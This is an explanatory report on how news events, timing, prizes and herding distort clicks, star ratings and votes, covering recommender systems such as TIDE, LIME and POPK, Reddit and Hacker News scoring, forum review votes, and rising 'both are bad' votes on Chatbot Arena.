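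The size of these effects doesn't carry over to chatbot ratings either. Jurors hear evidence for days and take an oath to be impartial, while someone voting on a chatbot's answer may spend only seconds on it, so the news could affect the voter more. But a prison sentence has no obvious correct length, which leaves much more room for outside influences than a question with a checkable answer does.

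The duration of the effect also varies between studies. Crime news influenced court sentences for a day. Satisfaction with the French government did not decline significantly in the weeks after the *Charlie Hebdo* attack.

Even a short effect can matter if many people vote while it lasts. Suppose an event raises the upvote rate for articles on a subject from 50% to 60% for one day. If article views are spread evenly over a 30-day month, the month's average rises by a third of a percentage point. If a third of the month's views come on that day, the average rises by 3.3 points, ten times as much, though the event's effect on each reader is the same in both cases.

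## Clicks and star ratings in recommender systems

A recommender system chooses which films, products or articles to show each user, and it usually learns from what people clicked, bought or rated. A burst of publicity can raise clicks, which show attention, while lowering star ratings, which show satisfaction. Whether a system favors items in the news therefore depends partly on whether it learns from clicks or ratings.

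Researchers usually discuss this as popularity bias. In most catalogues a few items collect a large share of the clicks, and a system trained on those clicks tends to recommend these items more often than their popularity warrants. The recommendations bring more clicks, which are used in the next round of training. Many engineers have tried to remove the effect of popularity altogether, for example by giving clicks on popular items less weight, but this also discards evidence of quality if good items attract more people.

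### When popularity rises and ratings fall

*Popularity Bias Is Not Always Evil* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined ratings from several sites, including Amazon, the film site MovieLens and the Chinese review site Douban. The researchers sorted the items in each dataset into 30 groups by popularity and compared the groups' average ratings. In many datasets, the more popular groups had higher averages, as we would expect if good items attract more people. In many others, the relationship was weak or negative.

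They then followed individual items over time. For each rating, they counted how many people had clicked on the item in the previous six months. They then calculated the correlation between these counts and the ratings for each item. For a large proportion of items the correlation was negative, meaning that people rated the item lower when it was more popular. This result leaves out items with no clear trend (p > 0.2), so it doesn't describe a typical item.

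Zhao and colleagues attribute the lower ratings to conformity. Some people watch a popular film because others have, and they enjoy it less than people who chose it for themselves. Their ratings lower the average even if the film's usual audience likes it as much as ever.

### How TIDE works

Zhao and colleagues built a recommender called TIDE that tries to keep the part of popularity due to quality and discard the part due to conformity. It uses three quantities:

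- Quality, q, is a single number for each item that never changes.
- Conformity, c, depends on the item's recent clicks. At time t, c(t) = β × Σ exp(−(t − t_k)/τ), where the sum runs over all the item's earlier clicks and t_k is the time of each one.
- Match, m, measures how well the item suits a particular user's tastes.

Each item has its own β, which sets how strongly its past clicks attract new ones. Zhao and colleagues expected β to be higher for a soap opera than for a science documentary. The constant τ sets how quickly a click's influence fades. They set τ to 10 million. If the timestamps are in seconds, that is about 116 days, and a click that old counts 37% as much as one from today.

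The model combines the three quantities into a score:

score = tanh(q + c) × softplus(m), where softplus(m) = ln(1 + e^m)

The tanh function levels off at 1, which limits how much even an enormous burst of clicks can raise the score. Softplus keeps the match term positive.

Training compares a clicked item with another item picked at random. It uses the same pairwise loss as reward models, which raises the clicked item's score relative to the other's. The training data contains no quality labels. If an item keeps attracting clicks when it has few recent ones, its q rises. If people click on it mainly when it already has many recent clicks, its β rises instead. To make recommendations, the system sets c to zero and ranks items by tanh(q) × softplus(m).

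In an invented example, Film A has a quality of 0.3 and a β of 0.002, and 400 people have just clicked on it. Film B has a quality of 0.5 and no recent clicks. Both suit the user equally well, with a softplus(m) of 1.

| | Score of film A | Score of film B |
|---|---|---|
| During the burst, when A's c is 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 232 days later with no new clicks, when A's c is 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| On any day, with c set to zero | 0.29 | 0.46 |

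A system that used the full score would recommend film A during the burst and film B eight months later. With c set to zero, it would recommend film B both times.

### Predicting clicks and predicting satisfaction

Zhao and colleagues tested TIDE on ratings of films from Douban, CDs from Amazon and products from the review site Ciao. The Douban dataset was the largest, with 7.4 million ratings by about 49,000 users. They divided each dataset's time span into ten equal parts, trained on the first nine and tested on the last. They counted every rating as a click, even a low one, so every "click" in these tests came from someone who went on to rate the item.

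With the conformity term left in, TIDE predicted later clicks better than the other methods on nearly every measure. On the Amazon data, its top 20 recommendations included 2.4% of the CDs that users later rated, compared with 1.9% for the next best method.

To test whether the model could predict satisfaction, they had it rank the items that each user rated in the test period and checked how many of its top three had received a high rating, such as five stars. They compared it with other methods, including matrix factorisation, an older method that describes each user and each item with a list of numbers and scores how well the lists match.

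| Share of the top three that users rated highly | Douban films | Amazon CDs | Ciao products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 44.2% | 69.4% | 54.9% |
| TIDE with conformity | 39.2% | 70.6% | 54.6% |
| TIDE with conformity set to zero | 46.5% | 71.8% | 58.7% |

Removing the effect of conformity improved the predictions on all three datasets. On Douban, the version of TIDE that predicted clicks best was worse than plain matrix factorisation at predicting which films people would like, so a system can get better at predicting clicks while getting worse at predicting satisfaction.

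The quality term also helped. When Zhao and colleagues ranked the Douban films by match alone, using the same trained model, the share fell to 39.3%.

The evidence that q measures quality is weaker. Zhao and colleagues compared the order in which q ranks items with the order of their average ratings, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.13 for Douban, 0.10 for Amazon and 0.08 for Ciao. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.13 means that q and the average ratings put two randomly chosen films in the same order about 56% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. Total popularity did worse, with values of 0.04, −0.06 and −0.03.

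Average ratings are a poor standard for this test, though, because they include ratings people gave while an item was unusually popular, which TIDE's designers consider distorted. A better test would compare q with ratings from people who chose the item without knowing how popular it was.

### News goes out of date

TIDE's central assumption is that an item's quality stays constant and only conformity varies. This is reasonable for a film, which doesn't change over time, but much less so for a weather forecast.

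Ryu, Ko and Kim (2025), in *Is This News Still Interesting to You?*, measured how long articles on a Norwegian news site kept attracting readers. They defined an article's lifetime as the time from publication until it had received 90% of its clicks. Among the 16 topics with the most clicks, consumer news had an average lifetime of more than two weeks and sport about 10 hours. In MIND, another news dataset, about 80% of articles received their last click within 48 hours of publication. Items in the Netflix data, by contrast, took an average of 32 months to accumulate 80% of their ratings.

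TIDE would handle a match report badly. With the τ that Zhao and colleagues used, a click would keep 99.6% of its weight after 10 hours, so the conformity term would barely have changed by the time most readers had lost interest. A developer could fix that with a much smaller τ, but the quality term q would still be constant, so with c set to zero, the report would score as highly a month later as on the night of the match.

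TIDE can also make the opposite mistake. It can't distinguish people's need for evacuation routes before a hurricane from conformity, because both produce a surge of clicks that fades. Setting c to zero would push a page of routes down the ranking just when people most needed it.

Lifetimes are an imperfect measure of usefulness too, because people can click only on what a site shows them. If an editor removes match reports from the front page every morning, they will have short lifetimes even if some readers still want them.

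Readers also differ in how long they stay interested. Ryu and colleagues divided readers into four groups by the typical age of the articles they clicked on. For travel news, the average lifetime was more than four times as long in the slowest group as in the fastest. Their system, LIME, therefore estimates a separate lifetime for each combination of reader and topic, and prioritizes articles that are still fresh by that measure.

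As evidence, they report that 90% of clicks fell within these personal lifetimes, compared with 78% for a lifetime set by topic and 56% for a single lifetime for all news. But they define a personal lifetime as the time by which a given share of that reader's clicks on the topic have occurred, so if that share is also 90%, the first figure is true almost by definition. An analysis of an existing recommender's mistakes is more informative. Only 22% of the articles it wrongly expected people to click on were still within the reader's personal lifetime for the topic, so many of its errors involved stale news.

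LIME handles time better than TIDE does, but it is trained to predict clicks. It learns when readers lose interest in a subject, and its training includes no information about whether they thought an article was good.

### Articles that compete for attention

The number of clicks an article gets also depends on what else is in the news, much as television coverage of a disaster depended on whether the Olympics were on. Azevedo, Suzumura and Yasui (2024), in *Popular News Always Compete for the User's Attention!*, tried to build this competition into a recommender's training data. They argue that readers already know about the day's big stories from social media, radio and other sites. Someone who reads about politics during the World Cup has probably heard about the football and decided not to read about it.

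News recommenders usually learn by comparing an article that a reader clicked with a few that the site showed but the reader ignored. POPK, a method by Azevedo and colleagues, replaces some of the ignored articles with the most popular ones at that time, whether or not the site showed them to the reader. If a reader clicks on an article about a local election and ignores four others, POPK might keep two of the four and replace the other two with the two most-read stories, both about the World Cup. The model then learns that this reader prefers local politics to football.

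This corrects for popularity by treating a lack of clicks as a choice. That inference is risky because the reader may not have known about the World Cup stories or may have read similar ones elsewhere that morning. In either case, the model learns a dislike the reader doesn't have.

Azevedo and colleagues added POPK to three recommenders and tested them on news data in Japanese, English and Norwegian, with mixed results. They measured accuracy with nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when clicked articles appear near the top of the first ten recommendations. In the best case, one recommender's score on the Norwegian data rose from 0.29 to 0.41. On the English data, another's score fell from 0.32 to between 0.25 and 0.29 when POPK chose popular articles by their clicks in the past hour.

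Azevedo and colleagues calculated the gains by comparing each original recommender with the best of six versions of POPK. The best of six will often beat the original by luck alone. The three original recommenders also scored 0.50 on the English data by another common measure, AUC, which is no better than random guessing, so they were weak baselines.

POPK can count either an article's clicks in the past hour or all its clicks so far. The hourly count is closer to news salience, the attention a subject has at a given time. But the version with the best nDCG@10 used total clicks in eight of the nine combinations of recommender and dataset. If POPK helped mainly by reflecting what was in the news at that hour, we would expect the hourly count to do better.

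### Netflix ratings over time

Conformity is one possible reason why ratings fall when an item is popular. The Netflix data suggests another, that some audiences suit a film better than others.

In *Collaborative Filtering with Temporal Dynamics*, Koren (2009) analysed more than 100 million ratings that about half a million Netflix customers gave to 17,770 films from the end of 1999 to the end of 2005. People gave higher ratings to films that had been in the data for longer. The average rating across all films jumped in early 2004, from about 3.4 stars to more than 3.6.

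Koren fitted a model that splits each predicted rating into two parts. The baseline part covers how generously the customer rates and how much people in general like the film, both of which can change over time. The interaction part covers how well the film suits that customer. The baseline should rise with a film's age if old films are simply better, while the interaction part should rise if old films have better-matched audiences.

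The interaction part rose steadily with a film's age. The baseline rose only for films between about 1,000 and 1,500 days old, and Koren suspected this was a side effect of the 2004 jump. When he limited the data to films at least 1,500 days old, which left about 44 million ratings, only the interaction part kept rising. He concluded that people will watch a new film even if it doesn't really suit them, but choose older films more carefully.

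This could produce the pattern Zhao and colleagues found. Many films are most popular when they are new, so if new films attract poorly matched viewers, ratings will be lower when recent popularity is higher. This could happen even if nobody follows the crowd, since a customer might pick a new film only because Netflix put it on the front page. Zhao and colleagues didn't adjust their correlations for item age, so they can't tell these explanations apart.

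A changed audience doesn't explain the jump in 2004, however. Koren considered whether newcomers with less refined tastes had raised the average, since most customers in the data first rated a film in 2004 or later, but customers who had been rating films since before 2003 also became more generous. Part of the rise came from better matches between customers and films, which Koren took as a sign that Netflix's recommendations had improved. The baseline also jumped once, at about the same time. Koren suggested that Netflix might have changed the labels on its stars, perhaps from "superb movie" to "loved it", but he had no direct evidence. Analysts who saw only the average could easily have attributed a rise caused by new labels to the news.

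Koren's model, unlike TIDE, allows a film's general appeal to change, for instance because one of its actors appears in a new film. It estimates the appeal separately for each period of about ten weeks, so it would blur the effect of a story that lasted a few days. Allowing for these changes improved prediction only slightly, reducing the baseline's typical error from 0.980 stars to 0.977. Also allowing each customer's generosity to change, including from one day to the next, reduced the error to 0.960. Each customer's ratings on any one day tended to cluster around a single value, perhaps because of the customer's mood or because each rating influenced the next.

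Koren also tried giving old ratings less weight to account for changing tastes. The faster he discounted them, the worse his predictions became, and he got the best results with no discounting. Old ratings still contained useful information about which films appeal to the same people. This result may not apply to news, where an article can lose most of its readers within a day.

### Prizes and disappointed audiences

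Prizes allow a cleaner test than gradual changes in popularity because they bring sudden attention on a known date and leave the work unchanged. In *The Paradox of Publicity* (2014), Balázs Kovács and Amanda Sharkey compared 32 pairs of English-language books on Goodreads, a site where readers rate and review books. One book in each pair had won a major award, such as the Booker Prize, and the other had been shortlisted for it. The data included 38,817 reviews, according to *Literary Prizes Make Books Less Popular, Study Finds* (Flood, 2014). Over the two years after the award, the winners' average ratings fell by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, as Dawn reported, while those of the runners-up held steady.

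Kovács and Sharkey tested whether a changed audience was responsible. They used each reader's past ratings of other books in the same genre to predict how that reader would rate the book (Chicago Booth Review, 2014). Before the award, the predicted ratings of winners and runners-up were equivalent. Afterwards, the winners' predicted ratings were lower. Since the predictions used only readers' ratings of other books, the fall must have come from the prize attracting people who didn't usually like that kind of book.

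Readers' tastes may not fully explain why ratings fell after a book won a prize, because the effect disappeared only when Kovács and Sharkey also adjusted for the books' increased popularity. They suggest that some readers feel less special when a book becomes fashionable, and mark it down. But a prize that makes a book popular also raises expectations, so adjusting for popularity can't distinguish readers who mark a book down out of snobbery from those who are disappointed by it.

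In *Experts, Information, Reviews, and Coordination*, Lagios and Méon found a similar pattern for the Goncourt, France's most prestigious literary prize. A committee gives the prize to the book with the most votes, and Lagios and Méon used those votes to estimate the effect of winning. The prize increased sales by 350%. It also brought more reviews on Amazon and made each review more likely to be negative.

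A prizewinner can therefore collect a larger number of positive reviews even though a smaller share of its reviews are positive. As with upvotes, a system will favour the prizewinner if it learns from the number of positive reviews rather than the share.

### Oscar nominations

In *Quality Disclosures and Disappointment*, Rossi and Schleef separate changes in who rates a film from changes in how raters react to it more directly than earlier studies did. They used MovieLens ratings of films nominated for Academy Awards between 1995 and 2019. The 427 nominated films averaged 3.84 stars before their nominations and 3.70 afterwards, according to HEC Paris' *When Oscar Nominations Make Audiences Harsher* (2026). That article presents the 0.144-star difference as the effect of a nomination, but the figure includes ratings from many years later and is not adjusted for who gave them.

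To get a better estimate, Rossi and Schleef looked only at the 40 days on either side of the nominations and left out ratings posted after the awards ceremony. They compared the change in ratings for nominated films with the change for other films over the same dates. They estimated that nominations lowered ratings by 0.018 stars, or by 0.027 stars after also adjusting for each user's rating habits.

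Rossi and Schleef then compared people who rated each nominated film after its nomination with people of similar tastes who had rated it before. To measure taste, they used a recommender algorithm that described each user with a list of 50 numbers, based only on ratings from at least 40 days before the nominations. If the fall in ratings came entirely from a changed audience, this matching should have removed it. With shorter and longer lists, the later group still gave ratings 0.03 to 0.05 stars lower. The difference without matching was 0.039 stars, so a changed audience explains little, if any, of the fall over those 80 days.

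This doesn't contradict the study of book prizes, which covered two years and found a much larger fall. Dedicated fans may still make up much of a film's audience in the first few weeks after a nomination, and people the film suits less may arrive later.

Rossi and Schleef attribute the short-term fall to disappointment, because a nomination leads people to expect more than the film delivers. Their analysis of what users wrote supports this explanation over snobbery or worse viewing conditions. MovieLens records when people rated a film but not when they watched it, so some people who rated it just after the nomination had probably seen it earlier. When Rossi and Schleef left out the first 15 days after the nomination, the estimated fall grew from 0.018 to 0.033 stars, as we would expect if those early ratings had diluted the effect.

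An effect of a few hundredths of a star is small, though it is more than 7% of the gap in ratings between nominated and other films before the nominations. It also depends on people taking a nomination as a sign that a film is good, and most news gives no such sign of quality. A bank failure, for example, makes an article about deposit insurance topical but doesn't suggest that it is well written, so readers who come to it because of the failure have less reason to be disappointed.

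The fall was largest among people who had rated few films. Rossi thinks they rely more on nominations when deciding what to watch, while regular filmgoers have other ways to judge whether a film will suit them. The fall was also larger on IMDb, which has a different mix of users, so an estimate from one site may not hold for another.

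## Votes in online communities

Most online communities rank posts by vote totals, which depend on exposure as well as on readers' opinions. On Reddit, a site made up of forums called subreddits, a post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes.

A post's timing can change its score in two ways. Clock effects depend on the hour or the day of the week, because more people read at some times than at others. They help posts on any subject, so they are mostly noise. News effects help posts about recent events, which can look like a lasting preference for those subjects. Most research on voting measures clock effects.

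### Posts made seconds apart

*Cats and Captions vs. Creators and the Clock* (Hessel, Lee and Mimno, 2017) found that scores on r/aww, a subreddit for pictures of cute animals, varied greatly with the time of posting. Posts made at about 6 a.m. US Eastern time had a mean score of around 64, while those made at about 7 a.m. averaged around 93, or 45% more. Scores were highest for posts made at about 9 a.m. and much lower by noon. Some of this variation may reflect who posts when, since the averages compare different pictures by different people.

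Hessel and colleagues wanted to learn which content people preferred, regardless of when it was posted, so they compared posts in pairs. Each pair consisted of two pictures posted to the same subreddit close together, on average 15 seconds apart on the busiest subreddits and 53 minutes apart on the slowest. The winner had to beat the loser by at least 20 points and have at least twice its score. They chose this method over dividing each score by the average for that hour, partly because expected scores on a busy subreddit change a lot within an hour, and partly because a single hit raises the average and makes everything else from that hour look poor. They then trained models to predict the winner from different kinds of information.

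| Subreddit | Average gap between posts | Correct from posting time | Correct from the poster's history | Correct from title and picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aww | 15 seconds | 50.2% | 56.3% | 67.1% |
| pics | 15 seconds | 50.2% | 55.3% | 62.7% |
| cats | 7 minutes | 50.7% | 54.6% | 65.9% |
| MakeupAddiction | 24 minutes | 50.4% | 60.9% | 67.7% |
| FoodPorn | 53 minutes | 49.7% | 56.0% | 65.8% |
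| RedditLaqueristas (nail polish) | 14 minutes | 50.6% | 68.4% | 66.4% |

Posting time predicted the winner no better than chance, so the pairing had worked. Content still predicted the winner in about two-thirds of pairs. People who judged a small sample of the pairs did about as well, picking the winner 60 to 73% of the time depending on the subreddit. Many results remained hard to explain. In one pair, 83% of the judges expected a cute rabbit to beat an out-of-focus duck, but the duck scored 115 and the rabbit 10.

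Pairing posts by time doesn't remove the effect of news. Suppose two people post animal pictures 15 seconds apart on the day a famous panda dies. Both pictures have the same potential audience, but a picture of the panda has an advantage it wouldn't have had a week earlier, and the data records the pair as a preference for the panda picture.

Pairing doesn't control for changing tastes either. When Hessel and colleagues tested their models on 1,000 later pairs from each subreddit, accuracy on r/MakeupAddiction fell from 67.7% to 62.7%. The pairs the model got right were on average 11 days closer to the training period than the ones it got wrong. But accuracy on r/pics rose from 62.7% to 66.0%.

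### The same picture posted again

Another way to study timing is to hold the content fixed. Lakkaraju, McAuley and Leskovec (2013), in *What's in a name?*, collected 132,307 Reddit submissions of 16,736 images. Each image appeared about eight times on average, under various titles and in various subreddits. One image, of a bear riding Abraham Lincoln, appeared 25 times. Four of those submissions had the title "'Merica!" or something close to it, and only the second did well. Neither the picture nor the title can explain the difference, which leaves causes such as the subreddit and the time of day.

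Some readers of a resubmission have already seen the picture, though, so it differs from the original in more than its timing. Scores tended to fall with each resubmission, and fell less when more time had passed. A picture that had succeeded in a large subreddit was also unlikely to succeed later in a small one. Lakkaraju and colleagues divided each score by the average for posts in the same subreddit at the same hour of day, then built a model of the adjusted scores that accounts for these effects. On a random sample of posts held back from training, the model explained 53% of the variation in the adjusted scores, and 62% when it also used the titles.

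The adjustment uses the hour but not the date, so it removes the effect of time of day and leaves any effect of news in place. Lakkaraju and colleagues attributed whatever their first model couldn't explain to the title. If someone reposts a picture of a politician on election night and it does well because of the election, this method attributes its success to the title.

News may have helped the bear picture, which first did well on its fifth appearance, under a title beginning "I believe this is quite relevant". But the model predicted a similar score from the subreddit, the hour and the picture's history, which left little for the title or the news to explain.

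Lakkaraju and colleagues deliberately left out the effect of subject matter. Earlier researchers had found that words such as "Obama" predicted how many comments an item would get, but such items succeed because they discuss Obama, not because they have a clever title. Leaving this effect out is sensible in a study of titles, but it is the effect that matters most for this report.

Titles had a large independent effect. Lakkaraju and colleagues posted each of 85 images to two different subreddits at about the same time, once with a title their model rated highly and once with a title it rated poorly. The posts with highly rated titles scored 10,959 in total, and the others scored 3,438. Because a title can make an old picture topical, comparing posts of the same picture doesn't control for topicality.

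Resubmissions also show how unreliable a single score can be. Gilbert found that Reddit users had overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them, according to *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018).

### How closely scores track quality

A post's starting position can strongly affect its final score. In *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, Stoddard (2015) studied articles on Hacker News, a site for links about programming and technology, that entered the main ranking with exactly three upvotes within half an hour of submission. Some started on the first page and others on the second or third, depending on the ages and scores of the other articles ranked then. Those that started on the first page finished with a median score of 35, compared with 5 for the second page and 4 for the third.

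News could plausibly affect votes by changing where an article appears. On a day with a big technology story, popular articles about it could fill the first page, and an unrelated article with three upvotes would start further down, much as disasters during the Olympics got less television coverage. Stoddard did not test whether this happens.

To estimate what scores would look like if every article had the same chance, Stoddard recorded votes and positions every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014, on Hacker News and several large subreddits. He then fitted this model:

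expected votes in ten minutes = exp(position + quality + a × age + b × log(score))

The position term measures how many people look at each place in the ranking. The terms for age and current score account for articles going stale and for readers being influenced by earlier votes. The quality term accounts for the remaining differences between articles. Suppose two articles have the same age and score, and in ten minutes the first gets 20 votes and the second gets 10, but four times as many people look at the first article's position. Adjusted for visibility, the first article has 5 votes to the second's 10, so the second has twice the estimated quality.

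Stoddard ranked articles by estimated quality and by final score. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.80 on Hacker News, 0.75 on r/todayilearned, 0.63 on both r/pics and r/videos, 0.59 on r/news and 0.54 on r/worldnews. Mediocre articles rarely became top hits. But the data leaves out articles that went largely unnoticed. People submitted about 5,000 articles to Hacker News in those two weeks, and only 1,500 reached the main ranking.

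The low figures for the two news subreddits are weak evidence that news distorts votes. They are not much lower than the figures for pictures and videos, and Stoddard's "quality" already includes topicality, because it measures how readily the people who saw an article voted for it that day. If a bank failure doubles the votes per viewer for an article about it, the article's estimated quality doubles too. The age term can't correct this, because it applies one rate of decline to every article on the site. His results are good evidence that scores reflect more than luck and position, but they don't separate an article's lasting value from that day's interest in its subject.

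Votes also arrive too quickly for the data to show whether opinions changed later. After 12 hours, more than 95% of articles had received over 90% of their eventual votes, so a typical score mostly reflects opinions formed during a single day's news.

### Following the crowd

When people see how others have voted, early votes can influence later ones, an effect called herding. Herding is hard to detect in ordinary data because a good comment attracts both early and late votes.

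Muchnik, Aral and Taylor solved this problem in 2013 by assigning the first vote at random. Their five-month experiment covered 101,281 comments on a site similar to Reddit. According to *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media*, some comments started with one extra upvote, some with a downvote and the rest with neither. The next person to see a comment with the extra upvote was 32% more likely to rate it favourably, MIT News reported, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. A false downvote attracted more downvotes, but it had no lasting effect because other readers corrected it with upvotes.

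Comments on politics, business, and culture and society showed positive herding, while comments on economics, IT, "fun" and "general news" did not. Nobody has a firm explanation, but readers of general news may already know something about the story and so rely less on other people's votes. *Culling the herd* (2016), an experiment with a video-on-demand service, offers some tentative support, since it suggests that herding may be weaker when people have outside information about quality.

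Herding can make success hard to predict. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let 14,341 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The others were split into eight groups, or "worlds", that developed separately, and they also saw how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song.

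In all eight worlds, the popular songs were more popular, and the unpopular ones less popular, than among people who chose independently. Different worlds also had different hits. The songs that the independent group judged best rarely did badly, and those it judged worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. The gaps in popularity and the differences between worlds were both larger in a version of the experiment that listed songs in order of downloads, much like a forum's front page.

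Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market*, reanalysed the data and found that download counts affected which songs people tried but not whether they downloaded a song after trying it. Herding may work differently for comments, because people have usually read a comment before they vote on it. But *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* reports that even there, part of the effect of the false upvotes came from more people voting.

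### From an early burst to a lasting score

Suppose two equally good posts appear on Reddit at the same moment, and after an hour the one about an event that has just happened has 100 points and the other has 10. When Stoddard studied the site, each subreddit ranked posts by the logarithm of their score minus a penalty for age. A tenfold lead in score counted as much as being 12.5 hours newer, so the topical post would stay near the top.

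Now suppose interest in the event disappears. Another 20,000 people see the topical post and 2,000 see the other one, and on each post the upvotes exceed the downvotes by 2% of viewers. The posts gain 400 and 40 points and finish with 500 and 50. Only 90 points of the final 450-point gap came from people excited by the event. The other 360 came from people who had no preference for topical posts but saw the topical post more often. Any herding would widen the gap further.

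These numbers are invented, but experiments have shown that a false lead can become real. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (Salganik and Watts, 2008), researchers inverted the popularity ranking on a music site used by 12,207 people. The false popularity became real over time for most songs, but not for the market as a whole.

Whether a lead lasts seems to depend on how much better the trailing item is. In *The marginal majority effect*, Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied choices between two options when people can see what others chose. Suppose 45% of people pick the worse option when the two are equally popular, 55% when it is just ahead, and 35% when it is just behind. Moving from just behind to just ahead then raises its share of new choices by 20 percentage points, which is more than the 10-point gap in appeal (55% against 45%). Once the worse option is in front, most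 newcomers choose it, and it can stay in front indefinitely. With these numbers, the chance that it does is at least 13%.

Gelastopoulos and colleagues checked this rule against three earlier experiments. When the advantage of being ahead was larger than the gap in appeal, the worse option won at least one trial for 28 of 29 questions; otherwise, it did so for 5 of 26. Large head starts sometimes disappeared. In one experiment, mostly on matters of taste, the researchers gave the less attractive option a false lead of about 110 to 10 on each of seven questions, and the better option overtook it every time.

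That correction took place over 3,500 participants. The median article in Stoddard's Reddit data received 38 votes, nearly all of them within half a day, so a better post has much less time to catch up. Participants in the experiments also saw both options, while a forum reader may never scroll far enough to find the better post. Leads caused by events are therefore more likely to last on forums than these experiments suggest, at least between posts of similar quality.

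The luck that produced different hits in different music worlds tends to cancel out across a large collection of votes, but an event raises the scores of many posts on the same subject at once. Herding then amplifies a difference that is already correlated with content, and a model trained on the scores could mistake that difference for a general preference.

### Votes on posts about events

A study could test directly for a news effect by comparing votes on posts about a subject before and after an event with votes on unrelated posts over the same dates. Parts of the Reddit studies described here come close to this comparison, but none of the studies makes it.

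Horne and Adalı (2017), in *The Impact of Crowds on News Engagement*, studied about 73,000 news articles posted to r/worldnews in 2012 and 2013. They found that features of the text, such as its emotional tone and how hard it was to read, helped predict an article's score. They did not control for time, and none of the features measured whether the subject was in the news. Plainly written articles could have scored well because of their style, or because they were more often about big stories.

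According to Stoddard, Leavitt and Clark (2014) examined which kinds of stories became popular on a subreddit devoted to Hurricane Sandy. Such a study can show what people want during a storm, but it can't show how much the storm raised the posts' scores, because a forum about one storm has no votes from before it and all its posts are about the storm.

The resubmitted images might allow a better test. Lakkaraju and colleagues released their data, which goes back to 2008, and some of the pictures probably show people or places that entered the news between submissions. A researcher could check whether those pictures beat the model's prediction by more than other pictures did when resubmitted. The titles would complicate this comparison, since people would probably have rewritten them to mention the news.

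### Voting again when the news has passed

Some communities judge their posts a second time. Every winter, members of LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, nominate, review and vote on a batch of older posts. The review at the end of 2020, for example, covered posts from 2019. The organisers chose the delay partly so that voters would no longer be "swept away in the news or excitement of the day".

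The Effective Altruism Forum ran its first review from December 2021 to February 2022, covering everything members had posted before 2021. Members could give a post up to nine points or take away up to nine, and the organisers suggested saving nine for "timeless" posts. Each member had a limited voting budget, and stronger votes used more of it. The organisers wanted to know which posts had proved valuable, since karma shows only how many people liked a post at the time.

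*Karma Police*, a forum post from about six months later, compares the review's ranking of its top 150 posts with a list of the top 371 posts by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth. The correlation between the rankings was 0.47, and more than half of the 150 posts weren't on the karma list.

The correlation of 0.47 is fragile. *Karma Police* gave each missing post a made-up karma rank of 1,000, though its real rank could have been anywhere from 372 to about 4,000, and a different choice would have changed the correlation. The comparison also leaves out posts that had high karma but did badly in the review, where we would expect to find posts whose karma the news had inflated. The paper warns that its analysis may contain errors.

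Even an exact correlation wouldn't measure a news effect, because the two votes differ in more than their dates. Karma comes from whoever was reading at the time, and members with more karma have stronger votes. The review drew on people who were still interested years later, and those who had found the forum's favourite posts useless had probably left. The review also asked a different question, about lasting value. Reviewing old posts takes more effort than clicking an upvote, so fewer people probably took part, and a handful of enthusiasts could change a post's ranking a lot.

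Other flaws make the two rankings agree more closely than they should. Members could sort posts by karma when deciding what to nominate, and at least one worked through the posts they had upvoted before. This made posts that got a lot of attention in their first week easier to find and remember, while a good post that nobody noticed was unlikely to be reconsidered. The forum's growth also complicates the comparison, because newer posts collected more karma than older ones of the same quality, and the adjustment for this can only be approximate.

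A subject can still be in the news after a delay of a year or more. Members reviewed posts about COVID-19 from the spring of 2020 during the Omicron wave.

A more useful comparison would be between posts about an event and other posts from the same month with similar karma, to see whether the event posts did worse in the review. Matching on karma matters because very high scores are usually partly due to luck, and posts that have them tend to score lower in any second vote, whatever their subject.

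Reviews take too long to help rank new posts, but people can try to predict their results. LessWrong has tried letting members bet on which posts will do well in its review, and *Karma Police* proposes ranking posts on the Effective Altruism Forum by similar forecasts. Someone who expects interest in a story to fade has a reason to bet against a post that depends on that interest. But if karma still influences which posts people nominate, good forecasters will also favour posts with high karma.

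## Votes on AI answers

Most forum posts get nearly all their votes within a day, so forum data rarely shows whether readers have become stricter. Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on replies from two anonymous AI models, is better suited to this question because visitors can compare the same two models hundreds of times over many months, and some of those models never change.

### Same models, harsher votes

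Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used Arena's public log to test whether voters' standards drift. From the votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024, they kept the 1,260,967 that compared two fixed models. These models were either dated versions that a company offers as unchanging, such as gpt-4-0314, or models whose weights anyone can download. Voters learned the models' names only after voting.

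Of these votes, 17.1% were "both are bad". Within the same pair of models, that share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had at least 50 votes in each of two periods, May–October 2023 and February–August 2024. The share rose in all fourteen from the first period to the second, and their average went from 15.5% to 23.3%.

This change does not show in the site's overall figures. "Both are bad" made up 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024. The models improved so much in that time that a typical one from August 2024 would score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023, counting a tie as half a win. Better models should have reduced the share of "Both are bad" votes, but harsher voting cancelled out the improvement.

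Chen and colleagues describe each vote with a threshold model. A voter sees two answers of quality q_a and q_b and has a threshold r, the lowest quality they will accept:

vote "both are bad" if max(q_a, q_b) < r; otherwise, prefer the better answer

Suppose two answers are worth 6 and 4 out of 10. A voter with a threshold of 5 picks the better one, and a voter with a threshold of 7 rejects both. A higher threshold can therefore lead a voter to reject both answers even though the gap between them is still 2 points. A voter whose threshold stays at 5 would also reject both after noticing enough new flaws in them. Votes don't show whether the threshold rose or the voter looked more closely, and Chen and colleagues count both as voters becoming pickier.

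From January to August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The increase came from votes that would otherwise have picked a winner, while the share of ties didn't change. Among the votes that did pick a winner, the stronger model's share had no trend (0.00 points a month, standard error 0.13).

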